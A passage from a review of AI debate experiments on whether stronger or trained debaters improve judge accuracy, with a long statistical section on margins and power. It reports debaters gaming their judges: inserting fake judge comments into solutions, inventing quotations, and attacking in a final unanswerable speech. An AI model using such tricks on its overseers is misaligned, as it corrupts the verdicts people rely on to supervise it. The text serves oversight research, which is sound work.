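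Each model received one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater. The judge counts as the debaters' opponent, so the Elo formula converts the gap between their ratings into the judge's expected accuracy. If stronger debaters made judges more accurate, the debaters' rating would fall as their general ability rose. For example, a judge rated 200 points above the debaters would be right 76% of the time, and one rated 250 points above them would be right 81% of the time, so this improvement of five percentage points would correspond to a drop of about 50 points in the debaters' rating.

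Engels and colleagues instead found that the debaters' rating stayed roughly flat on all four datasets. More capable debaters neither helped nor misled the judges noticeably. The judges' own rating rose with their general ability on three of the datasets and was mostly flat on BoolQ. Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' rating to stay flat because debate is adversarial, so a more capable model makes both sides stronger.

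The paper calls this result promising because an able judge might stay effective against very persuasive debaters. The lack of a fall in accuracy is reassuring, but the flat line on QuALITY does not reproduce the rise that Khan and colleagues found. The paper describes its results as consistent with earlier findings that better models can improve judge accuracy. For debaters this agreement is weak, because the improvement in the new data came from better judges.

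With only 20 questions per dataset, the experiment could have missed a small rise. The judges also included some very small models, which may have been unable to use a good argument. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large positive trend across this range of models, but it does not rule out a modest one.

Debate's lead over the other oversight games also needs a qualification. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate and at most 13.5% for the other three games. But debate's rate is barely better than chance, since a judge who picks an answer at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

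### Repeats that leave debater strength alone

Some studies that look like replications did not test the trend. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran 40 QuALITY questions through the code published by Khan and colleagues. GPT-4 Turbo played every role and best-of-N stayed at N = 1, so debater strength did not vary.

The judge was right on 16 of the 40 questions (40%) without help and on 33 (82.5%) after a debate. This clearly replicates the finding that debate helps a judge who cannot read the story. There was only one debater, so the result gives no slope for judge accuracy against debater strength. Comparing Fleming's 82.5% with the 75.6% that Khan and colleagues reported for their best-of-16 debater does not give one either. With 40 questions, the 95% confidence interval for Fleming's figure runs from about 71% to 94%, so the unoptimised debater's apparent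 advantage could easily be chance.

The consultancy result also contains an arithmetic error. The judge was right 13 times out of 40 when the consultant defended the wrong answer, and 39 times out of 40 when it defended the correct one. These average to 65%, but Fleming gives 57.5%. Debate still does better than consultancy, by 17.5 percentage points instead of 25.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o for both debaters in its main experiments on claims about COVID-19. Human judges, chosen for mainstream or sceptical views, were right 70.1% of the time after debates and 60.0% after consultancies. Default AI judges scored 69.8% on debates, and AI judges told to imitate particular kinds of people scored 78.5%. Changing the judge's instructions alone moved accuracy by almost nine points, so a test of debater strength has to keep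 the judge the same.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* likewise varies the judge and uses Claude Opus 4.5 as the only debater model. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* includes Elo ratings for four debaters, but its questions are moral dilemmas and matters of opinion with no agreed answers, so it has no measure of judge accuracy to plot against the ratings.

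Results on expert-level questions are more discouraging. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used three benchmarks of very hard questions with no hidden text, keeping only cases where two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. After a standard debate, weaker judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers. Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the models could change their minds and work together to find the source of their disagreement. The study compares protocols, so it cannot show whether stronger debaters would have raised the 49.2%, but it does show that debate can fail even when the debaters are much more capable than the judge.

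### When extra ability is useful to the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers an explanation of why that lead sometimes helps. It uses a different form of debate, in which a proposer writes a solution and a critic decides whether to agree with it. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its solution with no critic.

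The tests covered 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how much higher the judge's macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
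|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two results are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain for the larger Qwen pair also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions and shrinks to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

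A debater's bigger lead over its judge in problem-solving did not guarantee a bigger gain in the judge's accuracy. The larger Qwen debater and the larger gpt-oss debater were each almost nine percentage points ahead of their judges, but debate helped only the Qwen judge. The smaller Qwen debater led its judge by 13 points and did not help it.

According to the paper, a pair succeeds only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held for the three successful pairs and failed for the other two. The gpt-oss judge, for instance, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic. With one, this fell to 16% to 31%, because the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion as testimony.

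This fits the mistakes that Kenton and colleagues found in their logic debates, where judges were often shown the right objection and failed to use it. If the explanation is correct, a stronger debater will raise accuracy on open problems only if it can spot errors that the judge misses and the judge uses the objections it is shown. This would also account for the mixed results on closed tasks, since experimenters chose their judges without checking either condition.

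The experiment does not test the strength trend, because the judge changes along with the debater. Five pairs are also too few to establish a law, according to the paper. In a later account that adds mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues emphasize the judge more, saying that debate helps once the judge is above a capability threshold. The three code pairs fit either explanation, since the judge that benefited was the most capable and also had a better critic. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same judge with several critics of different strength.

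An earlier round of this work, reported by Elasky and Nakasako in February 2026, came closer to doing that. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Judges tended to accept plausible arguments when both debaters were wrong, and reading the debate made this worse. But on logic puzzles, choosing the best of four speeches helped debate more than consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako see this as a sign that training debaters could improve the results, though they call that speculative.

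### Results by study

None of the five experiments that measured a slope used a debater from 2026. Their most capable debaters included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Later debate studies used stronger debaters, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but did not compare several of them under the same judge.

In the table, "method" means the experiment compares Elo ratings from cross-play with judge accuracy, and "idea" means it tests debate with a different measure or design.

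| Study | Debaters | Questions | What it repeats | Strength trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, hidden text | 5 | 128 per task | Method, and the data for QuALITY | Found, but small |
| Kenton and colleagues, closed tasks | 5 | 128 per task | Method | No clear trend |
| Grade-school mathematics, 2024 | 7 | 100 | Method | Not found |
| Trained judge on MMLU-Pro, 2024 | A few OpenAI models | 500 for training the judge | Method, with a trained judge | Found, but may reflect the training data |
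| *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* | 5 | 100 | Idea | Found, but both axes use the same judge scores |
| Engels and colleagues | 13 | 20 per dataset | Idea, with some QuALITY questions | Not found; flat |
| Fleming | 1 | 40 | Original code and data | Not tested |
| Rahman and colleagues, main experiments | 1 | 121 claims | Idea | Not tested |
| *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* | 4 | 145 | Elo ratings only | Not tested; no correct answers |
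| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | 5, each with its own judge | 976 code, 120 logic | Idea | Not tested |
| Jiang and colleagues | Strong models against weaker judges | Three benchmarks | Idea | Not tested |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | 1 | 100 | Idea | Not tested |

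## Repeats with debaters trained to win

The slopes described so far come from debaters not trained to win, although Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. Kenton and colleagues note that the theory behind debate guarantees accurate supervision only once training has converged. They describe tests without training, including their own, as a proxy.

Researchers have trained debaters and tracked judge accuracy in four experiments. One at Anthropic in 2023 found no clear trend, and one at New York University (NYU) in 2024 found a small rise in accuracy. Both used QuALITY questions with the story hidden from the judge. Two experiments from 2026 used mathematics problems that the judge could see in full. Judge accuracy held up well in one and got much worse in the other.

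### Why training is the harder test

Best-of-N can only pick from arguments that the model already writes. If a model uses a misleading trick in one of every 10,000 arguments, the trick will turn up among best-of-32's candidates in about 0.3% of debates, too few to affect the results much. In training, each win with the trick makes the model slightly more likely to use it again, and eventually the model may use it in every debate. Training can also reinforce good habits, such as quoting the decisive passage, so it can move judge accuracy further than best-of-N can in either direction.

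Best-of-N may still indicate how judge accuracy changes as training raises debaters' win rates. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that used it in 2026 as a low-compute stand-in for debate training, cites earlier work in which both methods produced a similar curve of accuracy against win rate, with training moving further along it. An important difference, according to the group, is that best-of-N treats each question separately, so it cannot find a way of fooling the judge that works on every question.

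### No clear trend at Anthropic

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan (2023) trained debaters with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever earns reward. The debaters started as fine-tuned versions of Claude 2, and each wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's. The argument the judge preferred earned a reward equal to the judge's margin of preference, and the losing argument earned a penalty of the same size. Radhakrishnan trained on 1,586 questions and tested on 500 others.

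The debaters did become more persuasive. Their Elo ratings rose with training and also with best-of-N, and the two gains added up.

Later papers disagree about whether judge accuracy rises with debater strength. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* and the 2024 experiment on grade-school mathematics both report that it did not. Kenton and colleagues report an effect but call it weak compared with those of Khan and colleagues and Radhakrishnan.

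The original supports the first reading. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers, and the accuracy table compares three stages of the judge's training. The blind judge saw only the question and the two answers.

| Judge's training | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy of blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| Step 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
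| Step 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

Each figure in the second column averages over debaters of every strength, so the rise from 73.1% to 77.7% shows that the judge improved and is not a trend with debater strength. Radhakrishnan looked for such a trend by plotting accuracy against debater Elo separately for each judge, and did not see "any sort of strong effect".

Judge accuracy fell sharply when the debater with the wrong answer was more skilled than its opponent. Together with the flat trend, this suggests that training helped both sides about equally, as with the invented debater whose ratings for arguing correct and incorrect answers rise by the same amount.

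In early runs, before Radhakrishnan began training the judge, the debater also learned stock phrases that the judge favored. When defending a wrong answer, for example, it always began by admitting that the other answer might look correct at first glance. It would be harder to make such a trick common with best-of-N. Training the judge alongside the debater solved the problem, but this requires an answer key.

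Radhakrishnan thought the trend was probably missing because of the limited ability of the models of the time. The next experiment makes this explanation less likely, because it found a rise with a small open model.

### A four-point rise at NYU

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael, first trained Llama 3 8B to imitate transcripts of debates between people and transcripts from the best-of-32 GPT-4-Turbo debater that Khan and colleagues had built.

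The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on the verdicts of human judges. Fine-tuning made its stated confidence match its accuracy more closely. It also addressed the original model's bias towards agreement. That model had sided with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time.

The debater then learned from debates against itself:

1. Two copies of the model take opposite sides of a question, and the researchers choose one copy as the target.
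2. The target writes two alternative opening speeches and its opponent writes one, which gives two versions of the first turn.
3. In each version, the target writes two alternative second speeches and the opponent writes one. There are now four complete debates.
4. The judge reads each debate and gives a probability that the target's answer is correct. A second speech gets the probability from its own debate as its score. An opening speech gets the average from the two debates that contain it.
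5. These scores rank three pairs of speeches, one pair of openings and two pairs of second speeches. Training makes the model more likely to write the better speech in each pair.

The researchers did this once for each side of 1,252 questions, which produced 7,512 pairs. The improved model then generated another 7,512. They trained the final debater on both sets, starting again from the version that had only learned by imitation.

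Their training method is a variant of direct preference optimisation, which normally records only which of two texts is better. The variant also uses the size of the difference:

target preference = 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (score of speech 1 − score of speech 2)))

If the judge scores two speeches at 80% and 60%, the model learns to prefer the first about 80% of the time. If the scores are 62% and 60%, the target is only 53%, so a near-tie has very little effect on the model. Training never uses the correct answer, so the debater is rewarded only for persuading the judge.

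Arnesen and colleagues tested debaters from different stages of training on 433 new questions. Against an average opponent from this group, the imitation-only debater had an expected win rate of 31% and the fully trained one 67%, a gap of roughly 260 Elo points. Judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained debater. The paper gives a p-value below one in a million, though it is based on only 433 questions.

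Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive. The judge sided with them about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but its accuracy did not change. Consultancy accuracy averaged 68%, so by the formula in the section on Khan and colleagues, consultants won 36 points more often when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. If accuracy was 68% throughout, training raised their win rate from 54% to 68% when they were right and from 18% to 32% when they were wrong, a gain of about 14 points in each case.

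This is a fairer comparison than the one in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where the strongest consultants won over 90% of the time. The contrast with debate is still not entirely clear, because when Arnesen and colleagues limited consultants to one speech, judge accuracy did rise with the consultants' skill, though not by a statistically significant amount.

### What the debaters learned

The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the imitation-only version. Trained consultants quoted 70% less, though this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. The debater's extra quotation plausibly explains the higher accuracy, because it shows the judge more of a story it cannot otherwise read.

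To find out what an opponent adds, Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three forms of consultancy. In the table, "easier" questions are the 66% on which the imitation-only debater picked the correct answer when free to choose a side. Accuracies are averages over all stages of training.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
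| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, neither having seen the other | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beats single consultancy by nine points. Double consultancy, in which neither side sees the other's arguments, beats single consultancy by seven. Judges were also as accurate after one-turn debates, which leave no chance to reply, as after two-turn debates. Refutation therefore seems to have done little here, although Irving and colleagues expected it to be what catches a liar. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* similarly found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference on code and logic problems.

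Training against an opponent does appear to help. To the judge, a one-turn debate has the same format as a one-turn double consultancy, so the two differ only in how the models learned to argue. Judges were equally accurate on both at the start of training but more accurate on the debates in the second half. The researchers suggest that a baseless claim is easier to spot beside a well-supported one, so it earns less reward when there is an opponent.

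GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge, also decided the same contests. The debaters' win rates with GPT-4o correlated at 0.98 with their win rates with the trained judge, compared with 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the debaters had probably not just learned the quirks of one judge. But the test measures persuasion, not accuracy, and both judges are OpenAI models that may share weaknesses.

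The split between easier and harder questions also helps test the earlier worry that models may argue better for what they believe. On the harder third of questions, the imitation-only debater preferred to defend the wrong answer. If only belief mattered, judges should have been wrong on most of these questions, but they were right 65.7% of the time. Their accuracy also rose with debater skill, as it did on the easier questions. A model's choice of side is only a rough sign of what it believes, but this result is some of the best evidence that the truth itself was easier to defend.

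It is unclear why accuracy rose at NYU but not at Anthropic. Accuracy also rose in one-turn debates at NYU, so the number of turns is not the reason. Quotation is a better candidate. The amount of quoted text nearly doubled during training at NYU, while Radhakrishnan found that it stayed roughly constant. Llama 3 8B may have started out quoting too little, so that quoting more was an easy way to win debates and also informed the judge. In that case, the four-point gain could be a one-off. Arnesen and colleagues, however, see signs that further training would raise accuracy again.

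### Training on visible mathematics problems

Neither of the 2026 experiments plots judge accuracy against Elo. They follow the judge as training proceeds, which addresses the same worry less directly.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. The model played both a solver that wrote a solution and a critic that argued against it. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had no further training. It voted eight times on each debate. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The baseline had no critic, and the solver only had to satisfy the judge.

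The researchers measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Plain accuracy would be misleading because the solver's success rate changes during training. If 73% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 73% of the time without telling good solutions from bad.

Without a critic, the judge's coefficient fell steadily as the solver learned to manipulate the judge, for instance by inserting comments written as if they came from the judge. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key.

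Debate therefore kept the judge's performance from falling but did not raise it. It is uncertain how far this result extends to stronger debaters. When the team matched solvers and critics from nearby stages of training, the critic improved clearly only in about the first 25% of training and the solver in the first 40%. After that, the judge's stable performance mostly shows that it could cope with debaters that had stopped getting stronger.

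The stability also required a limit on the critic's length, which the team set at 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think exploiting the judge is "the default outcome" of debate training unless something restrains the players. When they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and shortening its replies, it did much worse, even with a critic. The critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply to the critic helped this judge, though it had not helped the normal one.

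A further test suggests that the judge was the bottleneck. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well when trained with the answer key, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. This result resembles the logic debates that Kenton and colleagues analysed in 2024, in which judges often ignored a valid objection.

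In the other 2026 experiment, the judge did become less accurate. Researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on problems from MATH, an easier set of competition questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solver proposed a solution, the critic attacked it, the solver replied and the critic spoke last. After the first 50 training steps, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened more slowly when the judge was the original Qwen model.

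The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. It often called the solution correct in its first speech, then denounced the solution in its last speech, when the solver could no longer reply. These results come from one run of each setup, but they are the clearest case so far of a judge losing accuracy as debaters train.

The solver's answers still kept improving. The solver can learn from a judge that rejects most solutions, as long as the judge rejects wrong ones more often than right ones. Debate training can therefore improve the solver even as the judge's verdicts become less reliable. A supervisor might accept this, but only if they want just the solutions and don't rely on the verdicts.

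Several differences might explain why one judge's accuracy held up and the other's did not. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues note that the Qwen model had nearly mastered its problems before training, whereas their own model still had much room to improve at both solving and criticising. The Qwen critic could also write several hundred words per speech. Speaking last cannot fully explain the difference, because the critic also spoke last in the main Gemini runs.

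The two approaches to strengthening debaters also gave different results on whether the critic needs to improve. Arcadia Alignment ran best-of-N tests on 28 questions in programming, logic puzzles and formal proofs. Selecting solutions against the judge alone sometimes made them more persuasive but less often correct. Adding an ordinary critic usually corrected this, and selecting stronger critiques brought no detectable further gain. In preliminary training runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, however, a critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than no critic.

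## Checking whether enough questions were asked

Many of the trends reported so far, including the four-point rise at NYU, are changes of a few percentage points in judge accuracy. Even if a paper has no error bars, readers can use the number of questions to estimate how large a change chance could produce.

### The margin on one accuracy

As before, the 95% margin on an accuracy is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Human judges in Khan and colleagues' paper scored 88% on 47 questions, which gives a margin of 9 points either way. Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions in each task, which gives a margin of 7 points at 80% accuracy. With 400 questions and 75% accuracy, the margin is 4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

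These margins assume that an average over many questions follows a bell curve, an assumption that is less accurate with few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true accuracy. At 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

The formula is least reliable near 0% and 100%. In Fleming's replication, the judge was right 39 times out of 40 when the consultant defended the correct answer, so the usual interval runs from 93% to 102%, although accuracy can't exceed 100%. If the judge had been right all 40 times, the interval would have had zero width.

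Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which contains every true accuracy that the observed score does not rule out. The Wilson interval for Fleming's figure runs from 87% to just under 100%. For a score of 88% on 47 questions, it runs from 76% to 95%, while the usual interval runs from 79% to 97%. For 75% on 400 questions, the two are almost identical, so the usual formula is good enough for the larger debate experiments.

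### The margin on a difference

A strength trend is about differences between debaters, and a difference carries the uncertainty of both accuracies:

standard error of the difference = √(standard error 1² + standard error 2²)

Suppose judges are right 71% of the time with a weak debater and 75% with a strong one, on 400 questions each. The standard errors are about 2.3 and 2.2 points, so the 4-point difference has a standard error of about 3.1 points and a 95% margin of error of about 6. The true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 10.

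This calculation treats the debaters as if they had argued different questions. Usually they argue the same ones, and Miller recommends comparing results question by question, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. For right-or-wrong verdicts,

standard error of the paired difference = √((d − g²)/n)

where d is the share of questions on which the two verdicts differ and g is the gain in accuracy. If d is 20% and the gain is 4 points, the judge is right only with the strong debater on 12% of the questions and right only with the weak one on 8%. On 400 questions the standard error falls to 2.2 points, and the interval runs from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 8.4. Two published accuracies do not reveal how often the verdicts differ, so readers who have only those can calculate only the wider, unpaired interval.

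Researchers often report a p-value instead, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. McNemar's test is the standard choice for paired verdicts. It uses only the questions on which the verdict changed. If the debaters were equally helpful to the judge, the verdict would be equally likely to change in either direction.

### More judgements on the same questions

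Khan and colleagues collected 953 human judgements, but on only 47 questions. Judgements on the same question are not independent, because the tempting wrong answer is the same for every judge, and the story either contains a decisive passage or doesn't. A question that misleads one judge will therefore probably mislead others. Treating all 953 judgements as independent would give an accuracy of 88% a margin of error of 2 points, compared with 9 points for 47 independent judgements.

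Statisticians measure the loss of precision with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgements per group, and ρ measures how alike judgements in the same group are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of judgements by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent judgements. With about 20 judgements per question and an invented ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 6.8. The 953 judgements are then equivalent to about 140 independent ones, which gives a margin of about 5 points. The 9-point margin is the worst case, in which everyone who judges a question reaches the same verdict.

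Repeated judgements help, up to a limit. Miller divides the noise in a score into noise from the sample of questions and noise from the randomness of each answer. Repetition reduces only the second. In one of his examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest reliably detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited repetition would reduce it only to 6.6.

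The number of model calls is a poor measure of precision. Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls but sampled only 128 questions per task. Engels and colleagues used 13 judges, but every judge saw the same 20 questions from each dataset.

Judging every debate twice, once with the answers in each order, creates the same problem on a smaller scale because it produces two verdicts per question. Counting 400 questions judged in both orders as 800 would shrink the margin from 4.2 points to 3.0 without adding any new questions.

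### Several questions about one story

QuALITY has several questions per story, and a debater that misreads a story may argue all of its questions badly. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which account for questions that share a passage, on two other reading tests. On RACE-H, a multiple-choice test with about three questions per passage, the clustered error was 1.10 times as large as the ordinary one. On DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, it was 3.05 times as large.

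The RACE-H figure implies a ρ of about 0.09. If 400 QuALITY questions came from 40 stories and had the same ρ, the design effect would be 1.8, and the margin on an accuracy of 75% would grow from 4.2 points to 5.7. The effect is probably smaller when comparing two debaters, because a story's difficulty affects both and partly cancels out.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a more extreme case, using grade-school mathematics problems built from templates. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to the next. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, but the ordinary 95% interval stayed about as wide and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

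Clustered standard errors are the usual remedy, but they are reliable only with many groups. When Qiu resampled whole templates, a similar method, the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. Bowyer and colleagues also found clustered intervals unreliable on small datasets. Qiu instead estimated ρ from earlier results on other questions and widened the interval accordingly, which restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. Debate researchers could do this with verdicts from earlier QuALITY experiments.

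### Error bars that pool several tasks

In their main comparison of protocols, Kenton and colleagues pooled tasks of the same type to calculate 95% intervals. The three hidden-text tasks have 384 questions in total, and the five closed tasks have 640. By the simple formula, an accuracy of 75% would have a margin of 4.3 points for the hidden-text tasks and 3.4 points for the closed tasks, compared with 7.5 points for a single task.

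Pooling questions in this way is reasonable for the average over these particular tasks, if the questions within each task are independent and the mix of tasks is fixed. Qiu shows how much a fixed mix matters, using competition mathematics problems in 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time when every draw had the same mix, but 58% of the time when each draw took all its problems from 12 of the 35 combinations.

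A claim that stronger debaters help judges on hidden-text tasks in general also covers tasks that weren't tested. Three tasks are too few to estimate how much the trend varies from task to task, however many questions each contains.

### A four-point gain with p below one in a million

The smallest p-value reported for a strength trend is below 10⁻⁶, for the gain in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

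A four-point gain on 433 questions is a net gain of about 17 questions. With one right-or-wrong verdict per question for each debater, the p-value is smallest if 17 wrong verdicts become right and no right ones become wrong. It then equals the chance of 17 coin tosses all landing the same way, which is 2 × 0.5¹⁷, or about 0.000015. That is 15 times too large. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because a gain of just under 4.5 points would be 19 questions, and p would be about 0.000004, which is still too large.

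In practice some verdicts will get worse, and then the same net gain is much weaker evidence:

| Share of verdicts that differ | Right only after training | Right only before training | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 17 | 0 | 0.000015 |
| 10% | 30 | 13 | 0.014 |
| 20% | 52 | 35 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 74 | 57 | 0.16 |

The reported value must therefore come from more observations or from a different test. An appendix to the paper supports this by reporting p below 10⁻⁴ for the easier and the harder questions separately. With one verdict per question, those p-values would require at least 15 net gains in each group, or 30 in total, but there were only about 17.

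The appendix describes these results as a relationship between debater skill and accuracy, so the test probably used debaters from every stage of training, not just the first and the last. Or it may have used the judge's probabilities, which contain more information than right-or-wrong verdicts. The paper does not name the test or mention any adjustment for repeated questions or shared stories. Arnesen and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could check.

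If the test pooled all the debaters, each question entered it many times. Treating verdicts on the same question as independent can understate the evidence for a trend, because it leaves in noise from differences in difficulty that a paired comparison would remove. It can also overstate the evidence, because neighbouring stages of one training run probably produce similar arguments about the same question. A simple comparison of two debaters whose verdicts differed on 20% of questions would need about 3,000 independent questions for p to reach one in a million.

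The gain may still be real. Four points is still the best estimate, and accuracy also rose when Arnesen and colleagues trained a separate model for one-turn debates. But if 20% of verdicts differed between the first and last debaters, comparing only those two gives an interval from roughly zero to 8 points. This interval is a better guide to results on new questions than the reported p-value.

### Two results near the 5% line

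Researchers conventionally call a result significant if p is below 0.05. Two October 2026 results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* fall on either side of that threshold. The paper compares judges' answers before and after they read a debate and reports enough detail to recover the counts.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements, ten on each of ten scientific topics, and presented each debate in two argument orders. That makes 200 debates, of which 198 count for GPT-5.2 and 190 for Claude Sonnet 4.

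| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | p from these counts | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 13 | 2 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 5 | 17 | 0.017 | 0.068 |

Pairing narrows the interval for GPT-5.2's gain a lot because the model changed its verdict in only 15 of 198 cases. The paired interval runs from 1.8 to 9.3 points. The unpaired interval would run from −0.9 to 12.0, which includes zero, so noise could not be ruled out.

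The reported p-values are larger because the researchers adjusted them for the number of tests they ran. Among 20 tests of effects that don't exist, on average one will have a p-value below 0.05. The Holm method guards against this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The GPT-5.2 result was third smallest of eight, so its multiplier was 6. The Claude result was second smallest of five, so its multiplier was 4. The p-value for Claude's drop is above 0.05 only after the adjustment, and the two results are closer in strength than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest.

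Both p-values are also computed as if the two argument orders were independent. The paper justifies this by reporting that judgements on the same topic are nearly uncorrelated, with ρ at most 0.04. But each topic has about 20 judgements, so a ρ of 0.04 gives a design effect of about 1.8, which makes the standard errors a third larger. Judgements of the same debate in its two orders may also be more correlated than judgements of different debates on the same topic.

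In the worst case, GPT-5.2's 13 improvements come from 7 pairs of statements and its 2 losses from 1. Counting each pair once, p is 0.07 even before the Holm adjustment. For Claude Sonnet 4, with 9 pairs showing improvements and 3 showing losses, p is 0.15. The true p-values probably lie between these and the reported ones. The study used a test that groups verdicts by statement pair for its open-source judges, and the same test would settle the question here.

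### How many questions would be enough

An experiment's power is its chance of finding a significant result when the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With a 5% significance threshold, the formula in Miller's paper becomes

number of questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gain²

When two debaters argue different questions, the per-question variance of the difference in judge accuracy is the sum of p(1 − p) for each debater, where p is the judge's accuracy with that debater. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 79% then takes about 1,730 questions per debater. When both argue the same questions, the variance is roughly the share of verdicts that differ, so the experiment needs about 980 questions if 20% differ and 490 if 10% differ. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for new evaluations.

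The next table applies the paired formula to the earlier experiments. The calculation assumes that there is one verdict per question for each of two debaters, that questions are independent, and that the two verdicts differ on 20% of questions.

| Experiment | Questions | Gain detectable with 80% power | Chance of detecting a 4-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics, 2024 | 100 | 12.5 points | 15% |
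| Kenton and colleagues, one task | 128 | 11 points | 17% |
| Kenton and colleagues, three hidden-text tasks | 384 | 6.4 points | 42% |
| Khan and colleagues | 400 | 6.3 points | 43% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | 433 | 6.0 points | 46% |
| Radhakrishnan at Anthropic | 500 | 5.6 points | 52% |
| Kenton and colleagues, five closed tasks | 640 | 5.0 points | 62% |

A slope fitted through many debaters can be more precise than these figures suggest, because each extra debater averages out some of the randomness in individual verdicts. But if stronger debaters happen to help more, or less, than usual on the questions chosen, adding debaters will not correct for it.

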